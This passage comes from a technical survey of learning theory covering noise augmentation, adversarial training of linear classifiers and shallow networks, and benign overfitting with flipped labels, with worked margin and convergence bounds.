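An older theory treats noise as a change to the loss function. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, considers a network that receives fresh noise every time it sees a training point. The noise has mean zero and variance η² in each coordinate. If it is small, the change in the network's output is approximately the slope of the output times the noise, plus a smaller term from the curvature. For the squared error, averaging over the noise cancels the part that is linear in the noise but leaves its square, so the expected loss gains a term

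(η²/2) · (squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the input).

The curvature term is multiplied by the difference between the network's output and its target. Bishop shows that, to this order in the noise, this term vanishes at the minimum if the network is flexible enough to output the average target for each input. Training with noise then has the same minimum as training without noise but with a penalty on steep functions. This penalty is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, a standard way of favouring smooth solutions.

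For a linear classifier and the logistic loss, the same expansion gives an extra penalty of

½ · η² · ‖w‖² · p(1 − p)

at each point, where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. The margin is a score divided by ‖w‖, so a penalty on ‖w‖ favours classifiers that reach their scores with a wide margin. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at the boundary and fades for well-fitted points, much like the gradient weight. Noise of length r spread over d coordinates has η = r/√d, which is the same combination that appears in the bounds of Rajput and colleagues. In 1,000 dimensions, noise of length 5.2γ has an η of only 0.16γ.

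Bishop describes the minimum of an average over unlimited samples of small noise, and a low average slope does not exclude a steep slope near a particular point. Rajput and colleagues instead consider a finite number of copies and bound the margin at every original point. Their guarantee has to hold even for the worst separator, so it is weak for a classifier chosen by a good training method. In a companion report, *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995), Bishop found close similarities between regularisation, early stopping and training with noise, and recommended explicit regularisation for most practical applications.

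The penalty view can also guide the choice of noise. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026) describes training a speech decoder on brain signals with recorded artefacts added, rather than uniform noise. To leading order, this penalises the decoder's sensitivity most in the directions in which the artefacts vary most. The theorems on random copies do not cover this case because they assume noise of equal strength in every direction.

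### Newer results on error rates

Recent theorems about augmentation mostly concern the error on new data instead of the margin. Mallory, Huang and Austern (2025), in *Universality of High-Dimensional Logistic Regression and a Novel CGMT under Dependence*, calculate the exact limit of this error for logistic regression on augmented data, as the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of original points. Earlier methods could not handle the dependence between copies of the same point. In their examples, the copies use structure in the data, for instance by shuffling interchangeable coordinates. Such copies greatly reduce the error when the engineer knows the structure fully, but the benefit can be negligible when the engineer knows only part of it.

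Input noise can also help when some labels are wrong. *Robustly Learning Monotone Generalized Linear Models via Data Augmentation* (2025) studies models that predict the label from an increasing function of ⟨w,x⟩, when an adversary corrupts labels. Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs and keeping their labels smooths this function and strengthens the signal that guides the algorithm towards a good w. The paper proves that this helps for its learning task, but calls such augmentation in general a "wild card" that can also weaken guarantees.

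Random perturbations are still a poor substitute for an attacker's. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares the two for linear regression on Gaussian inputs. Requiring accurate predictions under all but a fixed share of random perturbations adds an error of order at most 1/√d, which vanishes as the input dimension d grows, whereas requiring them under every perturbation adds an error that does not vanish. An attacker can put the whole length of a perturbation into the direction that changes the prediction most, and adversarial training does the same when it recomputes its perturbations at each step.

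## Adversarial perturbations recomputed at each step

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation of length r is easy to compute. It moves the point straight towards the boundary, from x to x − r·y·w/‖w‖, and so lowers its score from y⟨w,x⟩ to y⟨w,x⟩ − r‖w‖. (At w = 0 there is no boundary to move towards, and the point stays where it is.)

A point at distance m from the boundary has a score of ‖w‖(m − r) after an attack of size r. If m is below r, this score is negative and falls further as ‖w‖ grows. Under the logistic loss, the point's gradient weight therefore stays above one half, however large ‖w‖ becomes. In clean training, the weight of any correctly classified point fades as ‖w‖ grows, even if the point lies very close to the boundary. Adversarial training thus treats a distance below r as an error, which helps only if the training algorithm uses the gradient weights.

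### When any separator will do

Charles and colleagues first analyse adversarial training without gradients. The dataset has two points, γv with label +1 and −γv with label −1, where v is a unit vector. In each round, an attacker adds copies of both points, moved by r towards the current boundary, and all earlier copies stay in the set. The learner then returns any linear separator of the originals and copies. If r < γ, the learner can always return the maximum-margin separator.

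A learner that chooses its classifiers badly can still return a margin of only ε ≤ r for exponentially many rounds. Let the classifiers be unit vectors w₁, w₂, …, each with a component of ε/γ along v, so each has margin exactly ε on the originals. Round i adds the copy γv − r·wᵢ. A later classifier wₜ gives this copy a score of ε − r⟨wₜ,wᵢ⟩, which is positive when ⟨wₜ,wᵢ⟩ < ε/r. Within this family, round i therefore excludes only classifiers that point in nearly the same direction as wᵢ.

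Mathematicians call a set of unit vectors with a cap on their pairwise inner products a spherical code, and the largest such sets grow exponentially with the dimension d. Charles and colleagues conclude that the margin can stay at ε for at least

½ · exp( c(d − 1)ε²/(γ + ε)² )

rounds, where c is a constant. In 1,000 dimensions with r = γ/2, a code made of random vectors already allows more than 10²³ rounds with a margin of γ/4. Random copies had the same weakness.

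### A perceptron that stops at margin r

With gradient updates, the number of steps no longer depends on the dimension. The simplest case is the perceptron, an early learning algorithm that adds y x to w whenever it misclassifies a point. In the adversarial version, the algorithm picks a training point, attacks it, and updates w only if the attacked score is zero or negative:

new w = w + y x − r·w/‖w‖.

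Suppose that no input is longer than 1, training starts at w = 0, and r < γ. As before, u is the unit vector that attains the maximum margin. The proof by Charles and colleagues has three steps.

1. Each update raises ⟨w,u⟩ by at least γ − r, because ⟨y x,u⟩ is at least γ and the attack takes away at most r. After T updates, ⟨w,u⟩ is at least T(γ − r).
2. Let g be the vector that an update adds. Then ‖w + g‖² = ‖w‖² + 2⟨w,g⟩ + ‖g‖². The term ⟨w,g⟩ is the attacked score, which is not positive when an update happens, and g is no longer than 1 + r. After T updates, ‖w‖ is therefore at most √T·(1 + r).
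3. Since u has length 1, ⟨w,u⟩ cannot exceed ‖w‖. So T(γ − r) ≤ √T·(1 + r), which gives

T ≤ ((1 + r)/(γ − r))².

Once the updates stop, every attacked score is positive, so every original point lies more than r from the boundary. For γ = 0.2 and r = 0.1, the algorithm makes at most 121 updates. If it cycles through the data, it needs at most 122 passes, since every pass before the last contains an update.

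The updates' components along u add up in proportion to T, while the length of w grows only like √T, so the number of updates T is bounded when r is less than γ. This bound increases sharply as r approaches γ. In the same example, reaching 95% of the maximum margin, with r = 0.19, may take up to 14,161 updates. If r is at least γ, the updates never stop.

### Logistic regression under attack

For the logistic loss, Charles and colleagues study gradient descent that attacks all n points at every step and then discards the copies. Inputs again have length at most 1. The first step has size 1 and later steps have a constant size η, which must not exceed 1 or 1/(2r/(γ − r) + (1 + r)²). After t steps, the average loss on the attacked points is at most

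1/t + [¼ + (ln t)²/(γ − r)²] / (η(t − 1)).

This gives a margin because a point's attacked loss is at most ln 2 exactly when its attacked score is at least zero. If the average loss is below (ln 2)/n, no single point can have a loss above ln 2, so the margin is at least r. Reaching that average takes on the order of n/(η(γ − r)²) steps, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 points, γ = 0.2, r = 0.1 and the largest allowed step size, the formula gives about 170 million steps. That is polynomial, but far more than the perceptron's 121 updates. Much of the difference comes from the factor n, which appears because the guarantee for every point is derived from a bound on the average.

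Attacking every point at every step is expensive, so they also analyse training on one randomly chosen point at a time. The guarantee then applies to the average of the weight vectors so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, this average has a margin of at least r after a number of steps of order

(n/η) · [1/(γ − r)³ + ln(1/δ)/(γ − r)],

again up to logarithmic factors.

Clean gradient descent may need exponentially many steps in 1/(γ − r) to reach the same margin, which is consistent with its margin being of order 1/log t below the maximum after t steps. Charles and colleagues illustrate this with a single point, (1, 0) with label +1, and a bad starting vector, w = (0, c). Their published bound of e^(c/(1−r)) steps relies on a false inequality at the end of the proof. The rest of the derivation gives e^(cr/√(1−r²)) − 1, which lowers the bound from about 485 million steps to about 320 steps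 for c = 10 and r = 0.5. The number of steps still grows exponentially with c, but only because of the bad start. From w = 0, the first clean step already points in the best direction.

Adversarial training corrects the same bad start much faster. With η = 1, c = 10 and r = 0.5, it reaches a margin of 0.51 after six steps, compared with 0.17 for clean training. The attacked point's gradient weight starts at 0.99 and stays above one half until the point's margin exceeds r. The attack also adds a term to the update that directly shrinks the useless second coordinate of w.

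In experiments on two-dimensional synthetic data with γ = 1 and on two classes of the Iris flower dataset with γ ≈ 1.22, the margin rose quickly to r and slowly after that. A larger r generally gave a larger margin at any given step. Adversarial training also lowered the clean loss faster than clean training did.

### Where the training ends up

If an attack moves every point by the same length r < γ, it subtracts r from every point's distance to the decision boundary, so the same classifier still has the largest minimum distance. Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent under this attack does turn w towards the ordinary maximum-margin direction. They use the exponential loss e^(−s), which behaves like the logistic loss for well-fitted points.

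Their result on speed requires that the points nearest to the maximum-margin boundary span the whole space. The part of w perpendicular to u then stays below a constant. The length of w grows at least like (ln t)/(γ − r), up to smaller terms, so the angle between w and u shrinks like (γ − r)/ln t. For a fixed r, the attack therefore improves the constant factor, but convergence remains logarithmic.

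To get a faster rate, Li and colleagues choose r according to the planned number of steps T, so that γ − r shrinks like 1/√T and the cosine of the angle comes within about 1/√T of 1, both up to logarithmic factors. This requires knowing the maximum margin very precisely before training, which would be unusual in practice. Choosing r > γ changes the problem but doesn't necessarily ruin the classifier. The attacked loss then has a finite minimiser, which Li and colleagues show is also the minimiser of the clean loss plus a penalty on the length of w.

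In a small test with four points in the plane and r = 0.95γ, adversarial training made the clean loss and the direction of w converge much faster than clean training did. Li and colleagues also trained networks of several widths to tell handwritten twos from nines. Adversarial training made the clean training loss fall faster, most clearly for the narrowest network. They suggest that wider networks produce larger margins in their hidden layers and therefore need a larger r for the same benefit.

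The limit changes if the attacker may instead move each coordinate of a point by up to r. This attack lowers the score by r‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. It penalises some directions more than others, because among vectors of length 1 this sum ranges from 1 for a vector along one axis to √d for a vector with weights of equal size. Li and colleagues proved that training then approaches a robust maximum-margin direction, which separates the classes by the largest margin when each point is replaced by a cube of half-width r.

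For the single point (2, 1) with label +1, the ordinary maximum-margin direction is (2, 1). The robust direction is (1.5, 0.5) when r = 0.5 and (1, 0) when r = 1, which ignores the second coordinate. The ordinary margin falls from 2.24 to 2.21 at r = 0.5 and to 2 at r = 1.

In general, the ordinary margin of the robust direction is still greater than r, but r may have to be small because the cubes must remain linearly separable. In the worst case, this requires r to be below about γ/√d, or γ/32 in 1,000 dimensions.

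### Large steps and many coordinates

The convergence theorem of Li and colleagues for per-coordinate attacks requires step sizes that shrink exponentially with √d, far smaller than those used in practice. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) removes this restriction. For the logistic loss, gradient descent from w = 0 approaches the same robust direction for every constant step size. After t steps, the angle to that direction is at most of order (ln ln t)/ln t, compared with 1/√(ln t) in the earlier theorem.

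No general theorem can improve this rate. Feng and Paudice show this with the points (½, ¼) and (½, ½), both labelled +1, and r = ¼. The robust direction is (1, 0), and the attack moves the points to (¼, 0) and (¼, ¼). Both perturbed points pull w to the right, but (¼, ¼) also pulls it upwards, with a gradient weight that fades slowly. After t steps, w is (4 ln t, 4 ln ln t) up to bounded terms. At a million steps, these leading terms still put w about 11° from the robust direction.

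Although the direction converges on every dataset whose cubes are separable, no number of steps guarantees a small loss on all of them. For any r between 0 and 2 and any time budget T above 64/r, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the attacked loss at step T exceeds a constant that depends only on r. This holds for every step size. The dataset consists of one point with label +1,

x = (2, 1/q, 1/q, …, 1/q), with q = 4T² and q² small coordinates.

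Its length is √5 for every T. Each small coordinate is below r, so the attack can reverse its sign. The robust direction gives these coordinates no weight, but training handles them badly.

The first step starts from w = 0, where the attack has no effect, and gives every small coordinate a positive weight. The attack then changes each of these coordinates from 1/q to 1/q − r, which is negative, so the next step pushes the weight down. Once the weight is negative, the attack changes the coordinate to 1/q + r, and the weight goes up again. With a constant step size, the weights keep jumping across zero. The attack's damage is r times the sum of the absolute values of these 16T⁴ weights.

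For large η, the first coordinate adds at most 4ηT to the attacked score by step T, while the small coordinates together subtract at least ηrT²/2. Since T is above 64/r, the attacked score is negative and the loss is above ln 2. A small η keeps the jumps small, but the first weight does not grow enough within T steps, so the loss stays above ln(1 + r/192).

For r = 1, this last constant is only about 0.005, compared with an initial loss of 0.69, so the classifier may withstand the attack long before its loss is negligible. The construction also needs 1.6 billion dimensions for a budget of 100 steps. On any fixed dataset with separable cubes, the loss still falls to zero at a rate of about 1/t.

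The trouble comes from ‖w‖₁, which has a kink wherever a weight is zero, and the robust direction may have many zero weights. On this dataset, the attacked loss can rise infinitely often, whereas clean gradient descent has a transition time after which its loss only falls. Attacks of bounded length instead lower the score by r‖w‖, which has a kink only at w = 0. Charles and colleagues use the steady growth of ⟨w,u⟩ to show that w stays away from that point.

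### Attacking only some of the points

Suppose now that training attacks only a chosen part A of the dataset and uses the other points as they are. With s = y⟨w,x⟩ and loss ℓ, gradient descent then minimises the mixed objective

sum over A of ℓ(s − r‖w‖) + sum over the other points of ℓ(s).

Losch and colleagues train image networks on a version of this objective. In *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation*, Salehi and Hassibi (2020) identified the exact limit for the linear case. They let each point have its own attack radius, which may be zero. If the steps are small enough, gradient descent on almost every dataset approaches the separator with the widest margin when each attacked point is replaced by a ball of radius r and each unattacked point stays a point. This separator exists whenever r < γ. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and Salehi and Hassibi describe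 the convergence as quite slow.

By the same argument as for points moved in advance, the classifier's boundary is at least γ − r from every unattacked point and from the ball of radius r around each attacked point. An attacked point is at the centre of its ball, so its distance from the boundary is at least γ, while an unattacked point is guaranteed only γ − r.

Attacking part of the data can leave a smaller margin on the clean data than attacking all of it or none. Take (1, −1) with label +1 and (−1, −9) with label −1, for which γ = 1. If r = 0.5 and training attacks only the first point, that point ends up 1.05 from the boundary and the other 0.55. If training attacks both points or neither, both distances tend to 1. The same effect can be useful when some points are known to be less reliable. Salehi and Hassibi simulated Gaussian data with 100 points in 40 dimensions and perturbed 40%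 of the points. Their separator had a lower error on new data than the ordinary maximum-margin classifier when the perturbations were large, and about the same when they were small.

These bounds also do not depend on the fraction ρ of attacked points. For an unattacked point, the bound depends on its attacked neighbours. If it lies within τ of one with the same label, its distance from the boundary is at least γ − τ. As with random copies, attacking one point in each tight cluster can give the rest of the cluster a margin too.

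The classifier also keeps its margin if the objective includes both a clean and an attacked copy of every point. Each clean copy lies inside the ball around its attacked copy and adds no constraint, so training again favours the ordinary separator.

When r is larger than γ, the fraction ρ matters again. A short step from w = 0 along u still lowers the mixed objective if ρr < γ, the same condition as for the first step when points are moved in advance. If the attacked points lie far enough inside their own class, the two classes may even remain separable with the full ball around each attacked point included.

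The perceptron proof extends to partial attacks with little change. An update from an unattacked point raises ⟨w,u⟩ by at least γ and adds a vector of length at most 1, so the limit of ((1 + r)/(γ − r))² updates still holds. When the updates stop, attacked points are more than r from the boundary, but unattacked points may be arbitrarily close to it.

Charles and colleagues state their theorem on full gradient descent only for attacks on every point, but each step of the proof also works for the mixed objective. The resulting guarantee has the same gap, since it gives a margin of r on attacked points but only correct classification on the others. The theorems of Li and colleagues and of Feng and Paudice assume one radius for all points. For length-bounded attacks, the example with 1.05 and 0.55 shows that training under a partial attack need not converge to the ordinary maximum-margin direction.

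### Two-layer networks

For networks, the worst perturbation no longer has a simple formula. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) analyses both the search for perturbations and the training. The networks have one hidden layer of any width m with leaky ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope α between 0 and 1. The output weights are fixed at random signs times a constant, and training updates only the hidden layer, using one new example per step. The data are linearly separable with a margin γ greater than r.

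The attack searches for a perturbation by taking repeated gradient steps on the input, returning the input to the ball of radius r whenever a step takes it outside. Mianjy and Arora replace the usual loss in this search with the reflected loss −ln(1 + e^s). Both losses increase as s falls, so the same perturbation maximizes both. But the usual loss is almost flat at a point that the network fits well, while the reflected loss is steep there. This change lets them prove that the search finds a good perturbation if a sufficiently strong one exists. In their experiments, the reflected loss made no significant difference to test performance.

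The training half of the proof resembles the perceptron argument, but replaces u with a set of hidden weights that all point along the best linear separator, with signs that match the output weights. Every update moves the network towards these weights by an amount proportional to α(γ − r) and to the example's gradient weight.

As a result, for any search procedure that keeps perturbations to length at most r, at least one network produced during training has an expected gradient weight of at most ε on new attacked examples. A misclassified example has a weight of at least one half, so the expected share of new examples misclassified under that attack is at most 2ε. The number of training examples is of order 1/((γ − r)²α²ε²). For inputs of length at most 1, γ = 0.2, r = 0.1, α = 0.5 and initial hidden weights of total length at most 1, about 780,000 examples are enough for an error of at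 most 10%.

If the search always found the worst perturbation, this would mean that all but a fraction 2ε of new points lie at least r from the decision boundary. The theorem for the actual search is weaker. When the output weights are ±1/√m, an attack counts as successful only if the output, multiplied by the correct label and divided by the length of the hidden weights, falls below −2r(1 − α). A perturbation of length r can change this normalised output by at most r, so for α ≤ ½ no attack on a correctly classified point can count as successful. In that case, the theorem gives no information about how far such points are from the boundary.

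Mianjy and Arora note that smaller output weights allow a threshold arbitrarily close to zero. But smaller weights also shrink the outputs in the same proportion, so exactly the same attacks count as before. The gap closes only as α approaches 1. At α = 1 the network is linear, and the theorem bounds the full error under attack.

The training half also covers partial attacks, because leaving an example unchanged is one of the allowed perturbations. If training attacks each example with probability ρ, independently of everything else, the bound ε on the average gradient weight applies to attacked and clean examples together. Attacked examples are a fraction ρ of the total, so their average weight is at most ε/ρ and their error at most 2ε/ρ. Keeping the same guarantee under attack takes about 1/ρ² times as many examples, or 100 times as many when training attacks one example in ten. If the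 choice of which examples to attack depends on the examples themselves, as when training attacks only one class, the bound does not cover attacks on the other classes.

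## Flipped labels: fitting the errors and keeping the margin

Early stopping protects a network from false labels by ending training before the network fits them. On high-dimensional data, a network can also be trained until it fits every label, including the false ones, and still be accurate on new clean points. This benign overfitting is possible because each training point has a direction that it shares with almost no other point. The network can use that direction to memorise the point's label with little effect on its predictions for other points.

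### A hundred points in a hundred thousand dimensions

Suppose two clusters have their centres at μ and −μ, with true labels +1 and −1. Each input is its cluster's centre plus Gaussian noise of variance 1 in each of d coordinates. Let d = 100,000 and ‖μ‖ = 10, and let ten of the n = 100 training points have flipped labels. The noise in each input has length about √d ≈ 316, roughly 30 times that of the signal μ. But random directions in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so to keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the training noise vectors are exactly perpendicular to each other and to μ.

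The first step from w = 0 moves w along the sum of the vectors y x. The 90 clean points contribute 90μ and the ten flipped ones −10μ, so the sum is 80μ plus each point's noise times its given label. If w equals this sum, each training point's own noise adds its squared length, 100,000, to that point's score. The signal adds 80‖μ‖² = 8,000 for a clean point and subtracts 8,000 for a flipped one. The scores are therefore 108,000 for clean points and 92,000 for flipped ones, so one step fits all 100 labels, including the ten false ones.

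A new clean point also gets 8,000 from the signal, but w contains nothing that matches its noise. The noise adds a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation ‖w‖, about 3,262. So w classifies 99.3% of new clean points correctly. The average distance of all new clean points from the boundary, counting misclassified points as negative, is 8,000/3,262 = 2.45. This margin is positive but small compared with the inputs' length of 316.

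Further training changes little. In the limit, w points along the maximum-margin separator for the given labels, and each flipped point has accumulated 1.16 times as much gradient weight as a clean one. The flipped points' share of the total is therefore 11.4% instead of 10%. The average distance of new points is 2.37, compared with 3.02 if all labels had been correct.

The example requires two conditions. First, d has to exceed roughly n‖μ‖², because otherwise the signal would outweigh the flipped points' own noise and the first step would not fit them. Second, n‖μ‖⁴/d has to be large enough for the classifier to classify new points well, because the average distance after that step is about (1 − 2ρ)·√(n‖μ‖⁴/d), where ρ is the flipped fraction. The ratio n‖μ‖⁴/d is 10 in this example, and it sets the threshold in most of the theorems below.

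### The theorem for linear classifiers

Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, proved that the maximum-margin classifier behaves in this way when the noise vectors are only nearly perpendicular. An adversary may decide which inputs get a false label and may concentrate the errors in one region, as long as their overall probability is at most ρ. But the adversary must fix this rule before the training points are drawn. If ρ is below a constant and d is large enough, the classifier fits all the training labels, and with high probability its error rate on new data with equally noisy labels is at most

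ρ + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/d),

where c is a constant. Measured against the true labels, the same bound holds without ρ.

Chatterji and Long compare the spare dimensions to slack variables, which let an optimisation problem allow for individual exceptions. They also note that w can be accurate even when it points far away from μ. In the example above, the angle between them is about 76°. The classifier combines evidence from many weakly informative coordinates, so it can predict the right label even if w weights some of them wrongly.

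Their simulations used n = 100 training points with 10% of the labels flipped, and the dimension d ranged from 100 to 3,000. The classifier fitted every training label in every run. When the number of informative coordinates was fixed at 50 and they were reliable enough, adding uninformative coordinates first lowered the test error and then slowly raised it. When the number of informative coordinates grew like d^0.55 or d^0.65, the test error approached the best possible value. The theorem requires d to be larger than n², which is 10,000 here, so benign overfitting can also happen outside the range the proof covers.

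### Two-layer networks

Frei and colleagues extended this result to networks with one hidden layer of any width m. The network computes

f(x) = Σ aⱼ φ(⟨wⱼ,x⟩),

where the output weights aⱼ are fixed at random to 1/√m or −1/√m, and training changes only the hidden weights wⱼ. The activation φ is a smoothed leaky ReLU. Its slope always lies between some α > 0 and 1, and the slope changes at a rate of at most H.

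The data again form two clusters around μ and −μ, and the adversary is the same as before. The noise coordinates are independent, and the noise has a density that falls off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. Apart from this, the theorem makes six assumptions, all stated with one large constant C and a failure probability δ:

1. There are enough training points: n ≥ C log(1/δ).
2. There are many more dimensions than points: d ≥ C · max(n‖μ‖², n² log(n/δ)).
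3. The clusters are well separated: ‖μ‖² ≥ C log(n/δ).
4. Few labels are wrong: ρ ≤ 1/C.
5. The steps are small: η ≤ 1/(C · max(1, H/√m) · d²).
6. The starting weights are small: ω√(md) ≤ η, where ω is the standard deviation of each hidden weight at the start.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, gradient descent on the logistic loss then fits every training label and drives the loss as close to zero as desired. The error rate on new data with noisy labels is at most

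ρ + 2 exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)).

If each label is flipped at random with probability ρ and the noise is Gaussian, no learning algorithm can do better, except for the constants in the exponent.

The exponent contains a factor n that is missing from the linear theorem. In the example, ‖μ‖⁴/d = 0.1 becomes n‖μ‖⁴/d = 10. The improvement comes from a better estimate of the weight vector's length. Chatterji and Long add up the lengths of the n updates in a step, which gives a total of order n√d if the gradient weights are near 1. Frei and colleagues use the fact that the sum of n nearly perpendicular vectors of length √d has length only about √(nd).

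The error bound follows from a bound on the normalised margin, which is the correctly signed output divided by the length of all the hidden weights. From the first step onwards, its average over new clean points is at least a constant times α²‖μ‖²√(n/d). As in Mianjy and Arora's networks, moving an input by r changes the normalised output by at most r. The normalised margin therefore rarely falls far below its average on a random new point, and on a correctly classified point it is at most the distance to the boundary.

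The step size in the theorem is far smaller than anyone would use. With d = 100,000, η can be at most 10⁻¹⁰, and the theorem guarantees an average loss below 1/(2n) only after trillions of steps. However, the proof shows that the first step already fits every training label, as in the linear example.

### How the gradient weights stay balanced

The main step in both proofs is the loss-ratio bound, which states that no training point's gradient weight ever exceeds another's by more than a constant factor. The reason is easiest to see for a linear classifier. If gₖ is the gradient weight of point k, a gradient step raises the score of point i by

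η · (gᵢ‖xᵢ‖² + sum over k ≠ i of gₖ⟨yᵢxᵢ, yₖxₖ⟩).

If all inputs are perpendicular and have length √d, the sum vanishes and the score rises by ηd·gᵢ. A point with a low score has a high gradient weight, so its score rises faster and catches up with the others. For well-fitted points, g is close to e^(−s), and each step multiplies the ratio gᵢ/gⱼ by about exp(−ηd(gᵢ − gⱼ)), which is below 1 whenever gᵢ > gⱼ.

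Real inputs overlap slightly, and a network's slopes vary from input to input. Frei and colleagues handle both complications in four steps.

1. With high probability, every input has a squared length between d/C₁ and C₁d for some constant C₁, and the inner product of any two inputs is at most C₁(‖μ‖² + √(d log(n/δ))). For a given point, the overlaps with all the others add up to at most about n‖μ‖² + n√(d log(n/δ)), times C₁. The second assumption makes both terms a small fraction of d, so a point's score depends mostly on its own updates.
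2. Since the starting weights are small, the first step outweighs them and fits all the training labels. From then on, every gradient weight lies between e^(−s)/2 and e^(−s), and the proof can follow the ratio of the exponentials instead. Before a point is fitted, its gradient weight cannot rise above 1 however large e^(−s) becomes, so the two ratios could be very different.
3. Suppose the ratio of the exponentials for points i and j has never exceeded 8C₁²/α². If gᵢ/gⱼ is at most 2C₁²/α², the ratio of the exponentials is at most 4C₁²/α², and one small step cannot double it. If gᵢ/gⱼ is larger, point i's own update outweighs all the overlaps and the ratio falls. It therefore never exceeds 8C₁²/α², and no gradient weight is ever more than 16C₁²/α² times another.
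4. By the third assumption, the inner product of every input with its true cluster centre is between ½‖μ‖² and 1.5‖μ‖². An adversary who can only change labels therefore cannot find a point that pulls unusually hard in the wrong direction. With balanced gradient weights and a small enough ρ, the clean points win at every step, and the average output on new clean points keeps moving towards the correct sign.

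The proof requires ρ to be very small. It assumes that C₁ is at least 4 and that ρ is at most 1/(8C′(1 + 3/α²)), where C′ is the bound on the ratio from the third step. Even for α = 1, where the activation is linear, at most one label in 8,192 can be false. For α = ½, the limit is about one in 106,000. The idealised example keeps a positive average margin for any ρ below one half, so most of this restriction probably comes from the proof technique.

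### Hinge loss and the counting of updates

The loss-ratio bound fails for the hinge loss. Fitted points have zero gradient weight, so the ratio becomes infinite as soon as one point is fitted and another is not. The flipped points can then supply the entire gradient for a while. *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss* (George, Murray and colleagues, 2023) therefore bounds the total number of updates from flipped points instead of their share at each step.

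Each input in their model has length 1 and the form ±(√λ·v + √(1 − λ)·noise), where v is a fixed unit vector and the noise is a random unit vector perpendicular to v. The signal strength λ is the share of the squared length that lies along v. Each class has n training points, k of which have flipped labels. The network has one hidden layer of ordinary ReLU neurons, m for each class.

Training has one of three outcomes, depending on λ. The theorems all assume that k is at most a small fraction of n, that the steps and starting weights are small, and that d ≥ C log(n/δ)/τ², where τ bounds the inner products between noise vectors. The constants c and C can differ from row to row.

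| Outcome | Signal strength | Further conditions | Error rate on new clean points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network fits the false labels harmlessly | C√(log(n/δ)/d) ≤ λ ≤ c/n | n ≥ C log(1/δ), m ≥ C log(n/δ), τ ≤ cλ | At most exp(−cdλ²) |
| The network fits the false labels and does badly | λ ≤ c/√(nd) | m ≥ C log(n/δ), τ ≤ c/n, η < 1/(2mn) | At least 1/8 |
| The network never fits the false labels | c/n ≤ λ ≤ c/k | m ≥ 2, n ≥ C log(m/δ), τ ≤ cλ | At most exp(−cdλ²) |

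If all the constants are 1 and each class has 50 points, five of them flipped, in 100,000 dimensions with δ = 0.01, then false labels are harmless for λ between about 0.009 and 0.02. The network never fits them for λ between 0.02 and 0.2, and it does badly for λ below about 0.0004. None of the three theorems covers the range from 0.0004 to 0.009, which includes the earlier example (λ ≈ 0.001). The theorem for the logistic loss suggests that overfitting is still benign there.

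The proofs work by counting updates. In each update, a training point with positive loss adds η times its input to the weights of one neuron active on it, or subtracts that amount. Because all such points count equally under the hinge loss, a neuron's current weights depend only on its starting weights and how many times each point has updated it.

An update lowers the point's own loss by about η. Because two inputs overlap by only about λ along the signal, an update from a flipped point raises each clean point's loss by at most about ηλ, and the reverse is also true. Suppose that, at some step, clean points have a loss of at most a and flipped points a loss of at most b. The flipped points need on the order of kb/η updates to remove their own loss. Each of these updates harms about n clean points, which takes about nλ clean updates to repair. Working out both directions, George and colleagues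 find that from this step on

clean updates ≤ Cn(a + bkλ)/η and flipped updates ≤ Ck(b + anλ)/η.

Neither limit depends on how long training continues, so the updates must eventually stop. Flipped points may supply the whole gradient at some steps, but their updates end before they can undo what the network has learned from the clean points.

When the updates stop, each training point either has zero loss or activates no neuron and so has no gradient. Whether the network fits a flipped point depends on the neurons that favour its false label. In one step, the point's own update raises its input to such a neuron by η, while the clean points together can lower that input by about nλη. If nλ is small, some of these neurons stay active on the flipped point until the network has fitted the false label. If nλ is large, the clean points deactivate all of these neurons on the flipped point, so the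 network outputs zero there and the loss stays at exactly 1. Up to constants, the condition nλ < 1 is the same as d > n‖μ‖² in the linear example.

The harmful outcome can occur without false labels, even though the sign of ⟨v,x⟩ is a perfect classifier for every λ above zero. Gradient descent misses this classifier because the memorised noise outweighs the signal. On a new point, the signal learned from n training points contributes in proportion to nλ, while random overlaps with their noise contribute about √(n/d). The two are equal at λ = 1/√(nd). To prove that errors are common below this level, George and colleagues compare the network's outputs on x and −x. The difference between the outputs is linear in x because a ReLU satisfies φ(z) − φ(−z) = z. With constant probability, this difference has the wrong sign, and the network then misclassifies at least one of the two points.

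### A sharp transition in convolutional networks

*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) locates the boundary between harmless and harmful overfitting to within a constant factor. Each input has two patches. One is the signal, μ or −μ depending on the true label, and the other is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The network applies the same ReLU filters to both patches. A small constant fraction ρ of the labels is flipped at random.

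As in the theorem of Frei and colleagues, d must be larger than both n² and n‖μ‖²/σ², though here with extra logarithmic factors. Gradient descent on the logistic loss then reaches a training loss near zero. For constants C₁, C₂ and C₃, the error rate on new data with noisy labels is at most ρ + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C₂σ⁴d)) if n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁σ⁴d. It is at least ρ + 0.1 if n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C₃σ⁴d. With σ = 1, both conditions again depend on the ratio n‖μ‖⁴/d.

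The proof splits each filter into a part along μ and a part along each training point's noise. Both parts grow during training, but the coefficient of the signal part stays at about ‖μ‖²/(σ²d) times the sum of the coefficients for the noise the filter has memorised. This again requires balanced gradient weights. Since ReLU is not smooth, Kou and colleagues bound the ratio of these weights by tracking the memorised noise directly and showing that the scores of any two training points differ by at most a constant.

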